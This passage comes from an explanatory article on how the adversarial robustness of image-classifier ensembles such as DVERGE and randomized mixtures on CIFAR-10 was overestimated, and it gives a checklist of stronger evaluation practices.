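A simple calculation would have shown that the 61.1% robust accuracy measured with adaptive PGD for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was impossible. The pairs picked the hardened network about 90% of the time, so an attacker who ignored the second network would leave accuracy of at most $0.9\times45.7\%+10\%$, or about 51%. Under ARC, robust accuracy was highest when the ensemble picked the hardened network every time, so adding the second network did not improve robustness.

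Low transfer of attacks between DVERGE members makes them look better suited to random choice, but it again concealed many shared failures. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that each of three members kept about 87% accuracy on perturbations made for another member but almost none on perturbations made for itself. Attacking a single member would therefore leave a random mixture of the three with about 58% accuracy. At 8/255, adaptive PGD reduced the mixture's accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%. On average, ARC's perturbations fooled about two and a half of the three members at once.

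ARC's figures are only upper bounds on robustness. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) introduces ARC-R, a revised version that avoids favouring particular members and was stronger than ARC on CIFAR-10.

### What a credible test needs

Zhang and colleagues broke Ensemble everything everywhere with known techniques only, and argue that defence designers should apply such techniques thoroughly themselves before they claim robustness. For an ensemble, the re-tests suggest these checks:

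- Attack the ensemble's actual decision, and also attack every member alone and apply the results to the whole. If an attack on one member does more damage than the attack on the ensemble, the latter is too weak.
- Replace a vote or an unusual combining rule with a smoother one, attack that version, and then finish the attack on the original.
- Use an attack that can shift its effort between members, such as MORA or, for random mixtures, ARC.
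- Average gradients over any randomness, and report how accuracy falls when the attacker can repeat a query.
- Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and confirm that the attack succeeds on a modified model known to have adversarial examples.
- Measure accuracy at several perturbation limits.

The last check matters because two models can swap ranks as the perturbation limit grows. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 robust models and found that changing the ℓ2 limit moved 17 of the CIFAR-10 models by at least five places in the ranking. They propose scoring each model by the area under its curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. Adding DVERGE to hardened ensembles similarly helped at a small limit and hurt at larger ones.

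### Ensembles and the public leaderboard

RobustBench still ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a single perturbation limit. The choice of attack makes little difference to the measured accuracy of its leading CIFAR-10 models. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combines 17 attacks and finds accuracies less than one percentage point below AutoAttack's.

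Stronger attacks would therefore barely narrow the gap between these models and published ensembles. Even the best three-network voting ensemble from Devvrit and colleagues trails the most robust model in Bunzel's survey by about 15 points, although the leading single networks are also far larger.
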